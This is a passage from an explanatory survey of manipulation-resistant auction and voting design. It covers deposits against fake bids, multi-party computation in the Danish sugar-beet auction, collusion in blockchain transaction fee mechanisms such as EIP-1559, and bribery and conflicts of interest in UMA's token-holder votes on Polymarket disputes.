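Ganesh and Zhang also show that a smaller deposit would not always deter fake bids. If a single bidder's value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best reserve price is also 1. The auctioneer can commit to a fake bid of 1.1 and hide it if the bidder's value is between 1 and 1.1. The fake bid raises the price by 0.1 with probability 33.3% and loses the auctioneer the deposit with probability 3.5%. With a deposit of 0.9, the auctioneer gains 0.0333 − 0.0315 = 0.0018 on average, but a deposit of 1 turns this into a small loss.

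For some very heavy-tailed distributions, no deposit is large enough to deter cheating. In Ferreira and Weinberg's example, the bidder's value is at least $x$ with probability $1/x$, so every price of 1 or more earns 1 on average. The auctioneer commits to $n$ fake bids, very high and very far apart. If the real bid is below all of them, the auctioneer opens them all and sells nothing. Otherwise, it opens only the fakes below the real bid and charges the highest of those. Each fake adds almost 1 to the average revenue, as if the auctioneer could try $n$ prices at once. Real bids reach the fakes so rarely that the forfeited deposits average at most $1/n$. Cheating therefore earns at least $n - 2/n$, compared with 1 for running the auction honestly.

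Some distributions fall between these extremes, such as one in which values exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Here Ferreira and Weinberg's deposits can make the gain from cheating as small as desired, but cannot always remove it when there are several bidders. For ten bidders with this $1/x^2$ distribution, the formula they prove sufficient requires deposits of 16,000 times the reserve price to keep honest revenue within 10% of what cheating could earn.

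### Rising deposits and public ledgers

Essaidi and colleagues handle heavy tails by increasing the deposit with the price. Bidders commit to their bids at the start, and the price then rises in large steps, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. To stay in, a bidder must raise their deposit at every step. When at most one bidder remains, everyone opens their bids, and the highest bidder wins at the second-highest price.

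Suppose Ann has committed to a bid of 10 and the auctioneer has committed to a fake bid of 14. Ann stops raising her deposit once it reaches 16, and by then the fake bid also has a deposit of 16. Hiding the fake bid would cost the auctioneer that 16, while Ann would pay at most 10. The auctioneer could have abandoned the fake bid earlier and lost less, but without knowing where Ann would stop.

Essaidi and colleagues prove that this auction is credible for any distribution with a finite best reserve price. With suitable steps, the expected number of rounds stays constant regardless of the number of bidders. In the doubling version, an honest bidder never has to deposit more than twice their bid.

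Both auctions give bidders a somewhat weaker guarantee than the ordinary second-price auction. Honest bidding is an ex post Nash equilibrium, but it is not the best response to every strategy rivals might use. For example, if a rival planned to withdraw whenever Ann stopped at the reserve price, Ann would do better to stop there than to bid honestly.

Chitra and colleagues trace the remaining problem with the two-round auction to its private channels, which let the auctioneer run the auction at a different pace for each bidder. The auctioneer can collect Ann's commitment, ask her to open it, and then commit to a fake bid against Ben based on Ann's bid. Ann and Ben would each see what looks like a normal auction against one bidder they don't know.

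A public ledger prevents this because everyone can see all the commitments before anyone opens one. Chitra and colleagues prove that, with a ledger, deposits completely remove the gain for distributions in the middle range. For the same ten bidders, the sufficient deposit falls from 16,000 to 80 times the reserve price, which is still a lot to lock up for one bid. The auction can still fail for distributions at the heavy-tailed extreme.

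The proof assumes that nobody can keep a message off the ledger. Avarikioti and colleagues calculated that on a real blockchain, someone might bribe validators to leave messages out. If the validators left out the message that opens Ben's bid, Ben would lose both the item and his deposit. Credibility also covers only what the auctioneer can do alone, not collusion with a bidder. Such collusion is a particular worry when a blockchain's operators are auctioning space on the blockchain itself.

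It must also be impossible to turn someone else's commitment into a commitment to a related bid. In the Pedersen scheme, a commitment to a bid $b$ is a number of the form $g^b h^s$, where $s$ is random. An auctioneer who divides it by $g$ gets a valid commitment to $b - 1$ without knowing $b$. Once Ann opens her commitment to 10, the auctioneer can open the altered one as a bid of 9. Ferreira and Weinberg note that adding a suitable digital signature scheme prevents this.

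All such protection depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a candidate US standard for digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review.

### More than one winner

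With several items, the auctioneer can also lie about what is for sale. An auctioneer with two items might announce three and make sure that a fake bidder wins the third. Ganesh and Zhang prove that deposits on a public ledger still work if the rule about who can win together forms a matroid. In a matroid, any part of a permitted group of winners is also permitted, and a smaller permitted group can always add someone from a larger one and remain permitted. The simplest case is a sale of identical items, one per bidder.

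In a matroid, making room for two more real winners requires hiding at least two fake bids. The auctioneer loses a deposit for each, so the deposit that suffices for a single item is still enough. But if the auctioneer communicates privately, hiding one fake bid can make room for several bidders who do not know about each other. Ganesh and Zhang show that multiplying the deposit by the number of items is enough in this case when values are thin-tailed.

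Outside matroids, even a very large deposit can fail. Suppose the deposit is 10 and the reserve price is 1. The auctioneer invents Xavier, who can share the sale with anyone, and Yolanda, who can only win alone, and enters a bid of 12 for each. If both bids are opened, Xavier and a real bidder together beat Yolanda, and the real bidder pays only the reserve price. But if the only real bidder above the reserve price has bid 15, the auctioneer can hide Xavier's bid, so the real bidder has to beat Yolanda alone and pays 12. After losing the deposit, the auctioneer keeps 2 instead of 1. Raising the deposit does not help, because the auctioneer can raise the fake bids by the same amount. Sales in which some bidders want a whole bundle and others want parts of it often have this structure.

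### Replacing the auctioneer

Deposits give the auctioneer a reason to be honest. Another approach is to make every step of the auctioneer's work public while keeping the bids private. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2010), in *Perfect Implementation*, compare two ways of running a sealed second-price auction. If the auctioneer opens the envelopes in private, bidders have to trust the announced price. Opening them in public lets everyone check the price but also reveals every bid, so bidders who value their privacy may stay away or disguise their true values.

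Izmalkov and colleagues prove that a mediator who acts only in public can run any mechanism with a finite set of possible reports without anyone learning more than the outcome. Participants write their reports as strings of bits and encode each bit in five sealed envelopes containing small numbers. Every calculation consists of elementary operations on bits, such as AND and NOT. For each operation, the mediator follows a fixed routine of shuffling envelopes in a ballot box and opening some of them. The opened envelopes show only random numbers, but the remaining ones encode the correct result. After the last operation, the mediator opens the envelopes that encode the winner and the price.

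The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. A cruder method would prepare a separate envelope for every possible combination of reports. For two participants with 150-bit reports, that would take $2^{300}$ envelopes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

The proof also shows that each participant has exactly the same choices as in the original mechanism, and that no group can learn or do anything it could not before. The equilibria are therefore the same, and collusion is no easier. Izmalkov and colleagues contrast this with an auction in which everyone sends their bids to two of the bidders, who each announce the result. If the two announcements differ, everyone pays a fine. Announcing the correct result is an equilibrium, but so is announcing any other result the two agree on, such as a sale to one of them at a very low price.

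The theorem depends on physical objects. The envelopes must look identical, reveal nothing about their contents and resist tampering. The ballot box must shuffle them at random without anyone learning the order. The mediator must also carry out the routine, although everyone would see any departure from it. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali's *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, explains that a computer is no substitute because its maker could have built in a hidden function and because computers leak information about the data they process. Researchers have recovered cryptographic keys by measuring a device's electricity use. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to programs that bid over a network.

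### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. It can replace the auctioneer over a network, under different assumptions. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes what they believe was the first large-scale practical use of multi-party computation, an auction among Danish sugar-beet farmers in January 2008.

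Several thousand farmers had contracts to deliver beets to Danisco, the only processor in Denmark. After the EU cut its support for beet production, they needed a national market for trading these contracts. The farmers were reluctant to let Danisco run it, because bids reveal how productive a farm is and Danisco was renegotiating terms with them. But the market could not run without Danisco, which administered the contracts and held some of them as security for debts. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on who could see the data.

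Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system therefore jointly acted as the auctioneer. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. The system split every quantity into three shares, one for each party. For example, to share 20, it picks a random line that starts at 20, such as 20 + 5*x*, and gives the parties its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 25, 30 and 35. A second farmer's 10 might become 7, 4 and 1, from the line 10 − 3*x*. If each party adds its two shares, the results are 32, 34 and 36, which lie on a line that starts at 30, the correct total. The real system used remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share revealed nothing about the quantity.

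The three parties used such totals to find the price at which supply met demand. They compared the two totals at the middle of the price range, discarded the half that could not contain the answer, and repeated. They learned only which total was larger each time, and they could have worked that out from the final price. At the end, they revealed the price and the quantities each farmer had offered to trade at that price.

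About 1,200 bidders took part, and Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports about 2,400 bids. Of the farmers surveyed, 78% agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important. However, Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that a major reason for adopting the system was the need for a cheap electronic market, whether or not it was secure.

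The farmers still had to trust the three parties to some extent. Any two of them could have combined their shares and read every bid, and the system did not protect against a party that falsified its calculations. Bogetoft and colleagues considered this acceptable because none of the three seriously suspected the others of attacking the system, and none wanted responsibility for storing the bids.

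The arrangement suits a few known organizations better than an open market. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that many such protocols assume an honest majority of participants, and that an online auctioneer could create thousands of fake ones.

### Bidders with several names

Bidders can also use fake identities. This is useless in a second-price auction for a single item, because an extra bid can only raise the price its owner pays. It can be profitable when several items are for sale. In an example from Yokoo's work on VCG auctions, a bidder who would have won anyway pays less by bidding under two names. Fake identities can also keep the items from going to the bidder who values them most.

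Suppose one bidder values two items together at 8 and either one alone at nothing, while a second bidder values the pair at 6. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 6. But the second bidder can enter under two names and bid 7 for a different item under each. These bids total 14, which beats 8, so the second bidder wins both items. Each name pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value of the other bids that win. That total would be 8 without the name and is 7 with it, so each name pays 1. The second bidder gets a pair worth 6 for 2, and the seller receives 2 instead of 6.

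This is risky for a bidder who does not know the rival's value. If the rival values the pair at 13, each name pays 13 − 7 = 6, so the bidder pays 12 for a pair worth 6. But the bidder profits whenever the rival's value is below 10.

The safeguards against a dishonest auctioneer do not prevent this. The bidder can commit to a bid under each name, open both on time and get both deposits back. Multi-party computation would correctly calculate the result from the false bids. Selling the two items only as a bundle would remove the gain, but the seller could no longer split them between two bidders who each want one. If the VCG rules stay, preventing the fraud requires a way to tell that the two names belong to one bidder. Reputation registries have the same problem when one owner can pose as many reviewers.

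## Blockchain transaction fees, where the auctioneer is also a player

A public ledger makes it harder for an auctioneer to cheat, but someone has to write the ledger, and space on it is also for sale. In 2021, Bitcoin processed about 5 transactions per second and Ethereum about 15, far fewer than users wanted to send. Transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks, each assembled by a single participant. Most papers call this participant a miner, but "block producer" also covers the validators who do the job on Ethereum today. A transaction fee mechanism is the set of rules that determine which transactions get in, what their senders pay and who receives the money.

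Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, explains how a block producer's powers differ from an ordinary auctioneer's. The blockchain's software calculates payments from the block's contents, and the producer cannot change that calculation. But the producer fully controls the contents. It sees the pending bids, can leave any of them out, and can add fake transactions that look like real ones. It can also make private deals with users, in which the parties agree to deviate together and share the gain. Smart contracts can enforce these deals, so the parties do not need to trust one another.

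### A fake bid and a hired one

Suppose a block has room for two transactions, and Ann, Ben and Cal each submit one, which they value at 10, 7 and 3. Each winner pays the highest losing bid, which the block also lists because the software can calculate prices only from what the block contains. If everyone is honest, Ann and Ben pay 3 each and the producer receives 6. But the producer can add a fake bid of 6.9, which costs nothing because it loses. Ann and Ben then pay 6.9 each, and the producer receives 13.8.

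A ban on fake bids would not solve the problem, even if someone could enforce it. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, point out that the producer can hire a real bidder instead. For example, Cal could bid 6.9, still lose, and take a share of the additional 7.8.

Bitcoin uses a first-price auction. A fake bid then raises nobody's price, but users are back to guessing how low they can bid.

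### EIP-1559 step by step

Ethereum also used a first-price auction until August 2021, when it adopted a proposal known as EIP-1559. The new mechanism works as follows, with all prices per unit of transaction size:

1. The software calculates a base fee from the earlier blocks. Nobody can enter the next block without paying it.
2. Each user names a tip for the producer and a cap on the total price.
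3. The producer chooses which transactions to include. A block may be up to twice the target size.
4. Each included transaction pays the base fee plus the tip, or the cap if that is lower. The software burns the base fee, which means that it destroys the coins, and the producer keeps the rest.
5. If the block was larger than the target, the base fee rises, by 12.5% for a completely full block. If it was smaller, the fee falls, by 12.5% for an empty one.

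With a base fee of 5, a user who offers a tip of 1 and a cap of 10 pays 6, of which the producer gets 1.

One of the three properties Roughgarden tests this design for is that honest bidding is best for users. EIP-1559 has this property as long as the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee and a minimal tip. Users then face a fixed price and only have to decide whether the transaction is worth it. When demand jumps and the block fills up, users compete for space through their tips, as in a first-price auction. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between January 1 and February 5, 2024, or 2.3%.

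Honesty is also best for the producer, even when the block is full. A fake transaction does not change what anyone else pays, and the producer would lose the base fee on it. This result assumes that the producer cares only about the current block, an assumption that *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) calls short-sighted. A small block lowers the next base fee, which leaves users with more money for tips. Roughgarden compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which producers would earn more if they all kept their blocks small, but each earns more now by filling its own.

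The remaining property is resistance to collusion. Roughgarden calls a mechanism off-chain-agreement proof if the producer and the users cannot all do better through a private deal than by bidding on the blockchain in some simple, prescribed way. EIP-1559 has this property too. In a variant with a fixed tip, users cannot outbid one another, so honest bidding is still their best strategy even in a full block. But when the block is full, users who value a place highly have reason to buy one privately.

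| Mechanism | Honesty best for users | Honesty best for the producer | Off-chain-agreement proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winners pay the highest losing bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| EIP-1559 | Unless the block is full | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 with a fixed tip | Yes | Yes | Unless the block is full |

### Why Ethereum burns the base fee

Suppose the base fee is 5 and Cal values a place at 3. If the producer received the base fee, it could let Cal pay 5 on the blockchain and privately refund 3. Cal would pay 2 for something worth 3, and the producer would earn 2 from space that might otherwise stay empty. The base fee would then no longer keep anyone out. Burning only part of the fee wouldn't prevent such deals. If the software burned 2 of the 5, Cal's 3 would still cover the burned amount and leave 1 for the two of them to share. If the software burns all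 5, the loss is more than the place is worth to Cal, so no deal can leave them both better off.

The parties must also be unable to control how much is burned. If a first-price auction burned part of every bid, Ann could bid almost nothing on the blockchain and pay the producer privately. Under EIP-1559, that would not help her, because the base fee depends only on earlier blocks. Roughgarden notes that instead of burning the base fee, the software could pay it to the producers of later blocks, with the same effect on incentives.

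### Zero revenue and empty blocks

Chung and Shi use a stricter standard for resisting collusion. A mechanism is side-contract proof if the producer and a given number of users can never increase their joint gain by deviating, even at the expense of other users. They prove that if honest bidding is best for users, and the producer cannot gain by colluding with even one of them, the producer's revenue from fees is zero. This holds for blocks of any size and for mechanisms that use randomness.

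The argument is simplest without randomness. If bidding her true value is best for Ann, her price must be the lowest bid that would have got her transaction into the block. She can therefore bid above this threshold without paying more. If that increased the producer's revenue, the two could profit by agreeing on a higher bid, so the revenue must stay the same. It cannot jump at the threshold either. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the producer earns 1 more when Ann's bid reaches it. If Ann's value is 4.99, she can bid 5, lose 0.01 and share the producer's extra 1. Ann's bid therefore has no effect on revenue, and neither does anyone else's. Lowering all the bids to zero, one at a time, leaves the revenue unchanged, and there are no fees to collect when every bid is zero, so the producer's fee revenue must always be zero. Producers can still rely on the fixed reward of new coins that comes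 with each block.

When block size is limited, the only mechanism that prevents deals between the producer and a user is the trivial one, which never accepts any transaction. Suppose a mechanism accepts a bid of 10 when the other bids are 7 and 3. Now add users who each value inclusion at 11, more of them than the block can hold. At least one of them, Dan, is left out. The producer can ask Dan to bid 10 and then build the block as if the only bids were Dan's 10, the 7 and the 3. Dan gets in for at most 10, and the producer loses nothing because its revenue is zero anyway.

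Chung and Shi get around this result by counting a cost that the theorem leaves out. On a blockchain such as Bitcoin, a losing bid stays in the public queue, and the bidder may have to pay in a later block. In their "burning second-price auction", Ann and Ben would still pay 3 each, but the producer would receive only 3 and the software would burn the other 3. If Cal bids 6.9 on the producer's behalf, the producer gains 3.9, but Cal may lose the same amount by later paying 6.9 for something he values at 3. Without the burn, the producer would gain 7.8, which would make the deal worth the risk.

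This example assumes colluders expect the worst case. The less a false bid is likely to cost later, the fewer transactions the auction can accept. The idea may also fail on Ethereum, because Chung and Shi note that users there might be able to make a transaction expire.

### Two kinds of collusion

Because side-contract proofness is so strict, some mechanism might still have met Roughgarden's weaker standard. *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Gafni and Yaish, 2024) separates the two standards with a third-price auction. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal value a single place at 10, 7 and 3 and bid those amounts, and the winner pays the third-highest bid. Ann wins and pays 3. But if Ben bids 11, he takes the place from Ann and pays 3, so he and the producer together have 7 instead of 3. The auction is therefore not side-contract proof. It is still off-chain-agreement proof,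 because the place already goes to the person who values it most and nothing is burned, so the producer and all the users together cannot gain more.

Even under the weaker standard, Gafni and Yaish find that if a block has room for one transaction and the mechanism uses no randomness, only the trivial mechanism has all three properties. To resist collusion, the mechanism must give the place to the highest bidder whenever that bid covers a fixed burn. Otherwise the producer and the highest bidder would gain by leaving out the other bids. For users to bid honestly, the winner must then pay the second-highest bid, with the burn as the minimum price. But that price depends on a losing bid, which the producer can fake, so the producer has a reason to be dishonest.

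Gafni and Yaish prove that no randomized mechanism can guarantee the producer and users together more than 84.2% of what they would get if the place always went to the highest bidder and nothing were burned.

Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, working independently at the same time, showed that the true figure is zero. When block size is limited, no non-trivial mechanism in which users bid their true values has all three properties, with or without randomness. For the case without randomness, they argue that if all the users collude with the producer, the group will want the highest-value transactions in the block and will stage whatever bids lead to the smallest burn. In a collusion-proof mechanism, the burn can therefore depend only on the number of winners. Suppose that number is never more than two, and that bids of 10, 7 and 3 are high enough for the mechanism to accept two. For honest bidding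 to be in the users' interest, Ann and Ben must pay 3 each. Since the burn is fixed, the producer can raise the price with the fake bid of 6.9 and keep the whole increase.

Chung and colleagues found mechanisms that avoid the result by letting users bid something other than their true values or coordinate their bids, but they describe these mechanisms as contrived.

### Producers who compute together

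The deal with Dan works because a single producer decides what goes into the block. In *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, Shi, Chung and Wu (2022) consider a committee of producers that runs the auction by multi-party computation, as the three parties did in the Danish sugar-beet auction. Committee members can still submit fake bids, but if most members are honest, nobody can drop a real bid or change which bids are selected.

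This makes a simple mechanism possible even when space is limited. The software posts a price, the committee draws the winners at random from everyone willing to pay it, and the software burns all the payments. A single producer running the draw would rig it for an accomplice, but with the committee, honesty is best for users, for producers, and for any group of producers that colludes with one user. Shi and colleagues show that this holds even if the colluders see everyone else's bids first, so the benefit comes from enforcing the draw, not from keeping the bids secret.

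The mechanism fails once two users collude. Suppose the price is 3 and Ann, Ben and Cal are competing for two places. Each has a two-in-three chance of getting in, which gives Ann an expected gain of 4.67 and Cal nothing, because a place is worth exactly 3 to him. If Cal stays out, he loses nothing, and Ann is certain to get in and gains 7. Shi and colleagues prove that no useful mechanism can avoid this problem when space is limited. The committee's revenue also remains zero. Revenue becomes possible only if people ignore small gains. For instance, if space is unlimited and no group of up to ten users would bother to cheat for less than a dollar, producers can safely charge each user ten cents and keep the money.

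Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, look for a weaker protection that still allows revenue. They note that a losing bidder can harm others at no cost to himself. In the first example, Cal could raise his bid to 6.9 out of spite and cost Ann and Ben 3.9 each. They call a mechanism rational-harm proof if nobody can hurt an honest participant without also hurting themselves. Colluders may still profit, but not at the expense of honest participants. With a single producer and limited space, a mechanism can have any three of the following but not all four: honesty for users, honesty for the producer, this protection against a producer who colludes with a user, and positive revenue. With a committee in which fewer than half the producers misbehave, Zhang and colleagues construct a mechanism that has all four, but it has to use randomness.

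### Threats, encrypted bids and the order of transactions

A producer can also use threats. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) gives the example of a producer who announces that it will leave out the transactions of anyone who does not privately pay it $5. If even one user pays, the producer earns more than it would by following the rules. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) proves that EIP-1559 is vulnerable to such threats even when block space is unlimited, although it is then safe against collusion.

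Suppose the base fee is 2 and each user's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The producer earns the most, an average of 1.6 per user, by demanding 4 on top of the base fee. This prices out every user whose value is between 2 and 6.

One defense is a second-price auction with encrypted bids. The producer has to decide which bids to leave out, which fake bids to add and what minimum price to set before anyone can read the bids. As in the sealed-bid auctions with commitments, the producer gains nothing from fake bids chosen blindly if it cannot hide any of them later. The encryption must therefore guarantee that every bid is decrypted once the list is final. Ganesh and colleagues leave open whether such encryption is fast enough for a busy blockchain.

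Without encryption or randomness, they prove that posted prices are the only mechanisms that withstand threats and keep both users and the producer honest. Posted prices work only if space is unlimited and the software knows how users' values are distributed. In the example above, the software could charge 5, which is already the most profitable price, and give it all to the producer, who then could not earn more by making a threat. But if the producer knows that Cal's value is 3, it can again charge him 5 and refund 3. Ganesh and colleagues report that no mechanism can keep users and producers honest and also resist both threats and collusion, even with cryptography. Resistance to threats matters most when the producer deals with strangers, while resistance to collusion matters more when the parties know and trust one another, as when a cryptocurrency exchange produces blocks and its own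 customers send transactions.

So far, this section has covered only blocks in which every place is worth the same. In practice, a trade may get a better price if it comes before another one. Gafni and Yaish cite a 2024 result by Nourbakhsh, Hao and Jhumka that when users care about order, no mechanism without randomness can be both honest for users and off-chain-agreement proof. They also cite work by Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden showing that when producers have their own preferences about which transactions go in, honesty for users and honesty for the producer conflict even if nobody colludes.

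### Smart contracts that organize the bidders

Most of this research does not consider collusion among users alone. Chung and Shi reason that users have trouble finding one another because they come and go. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that a smart contract can coordinate them. In a Stackelberg attack, one participant publicly commits to a strategy that depends on what the others commit to.

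Suppose there are two places in a first-price auction, and Ann, Ben and Cal all know that their values are 10, 7 and 4. Normally Ann and Ben bid just over 4, gaining about 6 and 3, and the producer gets about 8. Now Ann publishes a contract that controls her bid. If Ben and Cal both commit to bidding the smallest possible amount, the contract bids twice that amount. If either refuses, it bids just over 4.

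If they accept, Ann gets a place almost free, and Ben and Cal each have a 50% chance of getting the other. Ben's average gain rises from 3 to 3.5 and Cal's from 0 to 2, so both accept, and the producer gets almost nothing. No one has to trust anyone, because the contracts place the bids.

The attack depends on the values being close together. If Cal's value were 3, Ben would gain 4 in the ordinary auction and refuse the lottery. In larger auctions, the leader can win over such users by promising them free places. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if values are spread evenly over a range, the attack very probably works when users outnumber places by less than 53%. It also works on EIP-1559 when a block is full, although users still pay the base fee.

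These results are theoretical and assume that users know one another's values. Landis and Schwartzbach argue that users can estimate them fairly well in a large market, and that services already predict the tips needed on Ethereum. Ann's contract would also have to get onto a blockchain first, and a producer who recognized it could leave it out.

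## Disputed facts settled by a vote of token holders

Ann's contract could organize the bidders because everything it depended on was recorded on the blockchain. A contract that pays out when a team wins or a hired agent finishes a job needs an oracle to report whether that happened, so whoever controls the oracle's answer can decide who gets paid.

UMA is an oracle that takes its answers from people who lose money if others judge them wrong. On Polymarket, a prediction market that relies on UMA, traders buy shares in the possible answers to a question, usually Yes and No. A share in the winning answer pays $1 and the others pay nothing, so a Yes price of 9 cents implies about a 9% chance of Yes.

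### From a proposal to a vote

UMA and Polymarket describe the procedure in their documentation:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A dispute opens a second round of proposals. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's own token.
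4. After a day or two of debate online, holders who have staked their tokens vote in proportion to their stake. They have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 to open them.
5. An answer wins if it receives the votes of at least 65% of all staked tokens. Otherwise the question moves to another voting round.

According to UMA's *FAQs*, anyone who votes against the majority or misses the vote loses 0.1% of their stake, which goes to those who voted with the majority. A disputer receives half of the proposer's bond if right and loses their own bond if wrong.

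Few questions reach a vote. UMA says it settles 99.8% without one, while *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Both figures can be true because a first dispute on Polymarket leads only to a new proposal. A wrong answer can still go undisputed if nobody checks it within two hours.

### Why voters would tell the truth

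UMA pays voters for agreeing with one another because it has no independent record of the truth to check their votes against. It could pay everyone a flat fee instead, but *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that anonymous jurors with no interest in a case could then vote at random instead of studying the evidence.

If every voter expects the others to vote truthfully, each does best by doing the same, so honesty is an equilibrium. The sealed votes are meant to keep voters from copying one another. Each has to guess what the others will choose, and the truth is the obvious guess. Economists call such an answer a focal point, or Schelling point. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) illustrates it with people who must all pick the same square without talking. If only one square is black, most will pick that one.

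Any other square would also be an equilibrium if everyone expected it. In the same way, if the true answer is No but all voters expect Yes to win, anyone who votes No loses 0.1% of their stake. Voters therefore have to predict how the others will vote. For a football score, that gives the same answer as reporting the truth. On an ambiguous question, voters may look for some other signal, such as the known wishes of a large token holder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, warns that people may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed a wrong answer. Sealed votes offer little protection, because a large holder can still announce its vote.

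### What a majority costs

UMA tries to deter deliberate takeovers by making them cost more than they could earn. It says an attacker would need 65% of all tokens. Unstaking takes a week, and UMA expects the token's price to collapse in that time if voters have approved a false answer.

According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million in July 2025, and a single Polymarket question had by then attracted $242 million in trading. Buying 65% of the tokens would have cost about $62 million, or more once the buying drove up the price.

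That comparison overstates the danger, because trading volume counts a share again each time it changes hands. The attacker's profit depends on how many shares in the false answer it can buy cheaply. If the attacker held $62 million in tokens and the attack halved their value, it would lose $31 million. To recover that, it would need to buy more than 34 million shares at 10 cents each, far more than most markets could supply.

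But the calculation assumes a single attacker who starts with no tokens and a token whose price collapses after the attack. *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and that the top 13 controlled more than 65%. Any group with more than 35% of the votes can also block a result. If the false answer is arguable, the price may hardly fall.

The threat of a price collapse is also weaker for small holders. Suppose someone owns 0.1% of the tokens, worth $95,000. If the price halves, they lose $47,500 however they voted, and their own vote will almost never decide the result, so a bribe far below $47,500 could be enough to buy it. Newman makes this argument about blockchain miners in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. Each small miner bears little of the damage from a successful attack, so bribing a majority of them can cost much less than their combined loss.

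### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

A briber can do better by making the payment conditional. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is No, and voters earn 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. Someone who has bet on Yes promises 1.1 to everyone who votes Yes, payable only if No wins.

| | You vote No (true) | You vote Yes (false) |
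|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | 1 | 1.1 |
| Most others vote Yes | 0 | 1 |

Voting Yes pays more in both rows, so even a voter who is sure the bribe will fail gains by accepting it. If everyone reasons this way, Yes wins and the briber owes nothing. The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable. That money can be locked in a smart contract, like those that enforce collusion among bidders.

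Under UMA's rules, the promise would have to cover the 0.1% penalty (10 tokens for someone with 10,000 staked) and the voter's share of the penalties that others pay. UMA says that its real security comes from the token's value, but the example of the small holder shows that fear of a price collapse gives an individual little reason to refuse.

Buterin considers several defenses. One, from Paul Sztorc, requires voters to post large deposits and takes more from the minority when the vote is closer. If a voter could lose a deposit of 100, the briber would have to promise more than 101 instead of 1.1, and prove that it could pay that to almost half the voters. Another defense lets each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, so a briber would have to corrupt every later round too. Buterin notes that the briber might only have to actually pay the voters in one distant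 round, because everyone before them would then expect the bribe to succeed. Voters could also agree to split 51 to 49, so that the truth wins and the 49% collect the bribe. But each of the 51% would earn more by switching sides, so the agreement would fail.

In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin describes this as a general weakness of systems that depend on a majority, since an attacker large enough to succeed pays nothing. Bitcoin mining is open to the same kind of bribe and has survived. Buterin suggests that enough people may act honestly to keep attackers from being sure of success, so voting systems may also work in practice. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* also argues that the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant, partly because a trader who has bet on No can make the opposite promise. Voters on the losing side then receive 1.1 whichever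 answer wins, so voters would rather be in the minority, and one of the bribers has to pay.

### The minerals market and later disputes

Token holders who vote on disputed Polymarket questions can also bet on them, which can give them a financial reason to vote dishonestly even if no one bribes them. A voter with $1 million in tokens risks $1,000 by voting against the majority. If that voter holds 50,000 Yes shares, a Yes result pays them $50,000.

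In March 2025, traders were betting in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) reports that the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25. The market resolved to Yes, although Ukraine had not officially agreed. According to *Accord* (2026), one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome. This was well short of the 65% needed, so other holders must have voted the same way. Some may have thought Yes was correct, and others may have followed the large holder to avoid the penalty.

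Polymarket called the incident unprecedented and refused refunds. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that UMA responded in August 2025 by restricting proposals to 37 vetted addresses, although Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. The restriction may prevent careless proposals, but it does not change who votes.

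The $242 million market in July 2025 was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. It resolved to No after a dispute over what counts as a suit.

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power. The number of disputed markets in 2026 had already passed 1,150, more than in all of 2025. These figures show a conflict of interest, but not how often it changed a result. One voter who admitted to regularly ruling on his own bets told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest", and having bet on a question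 does give voters a reason to study it.

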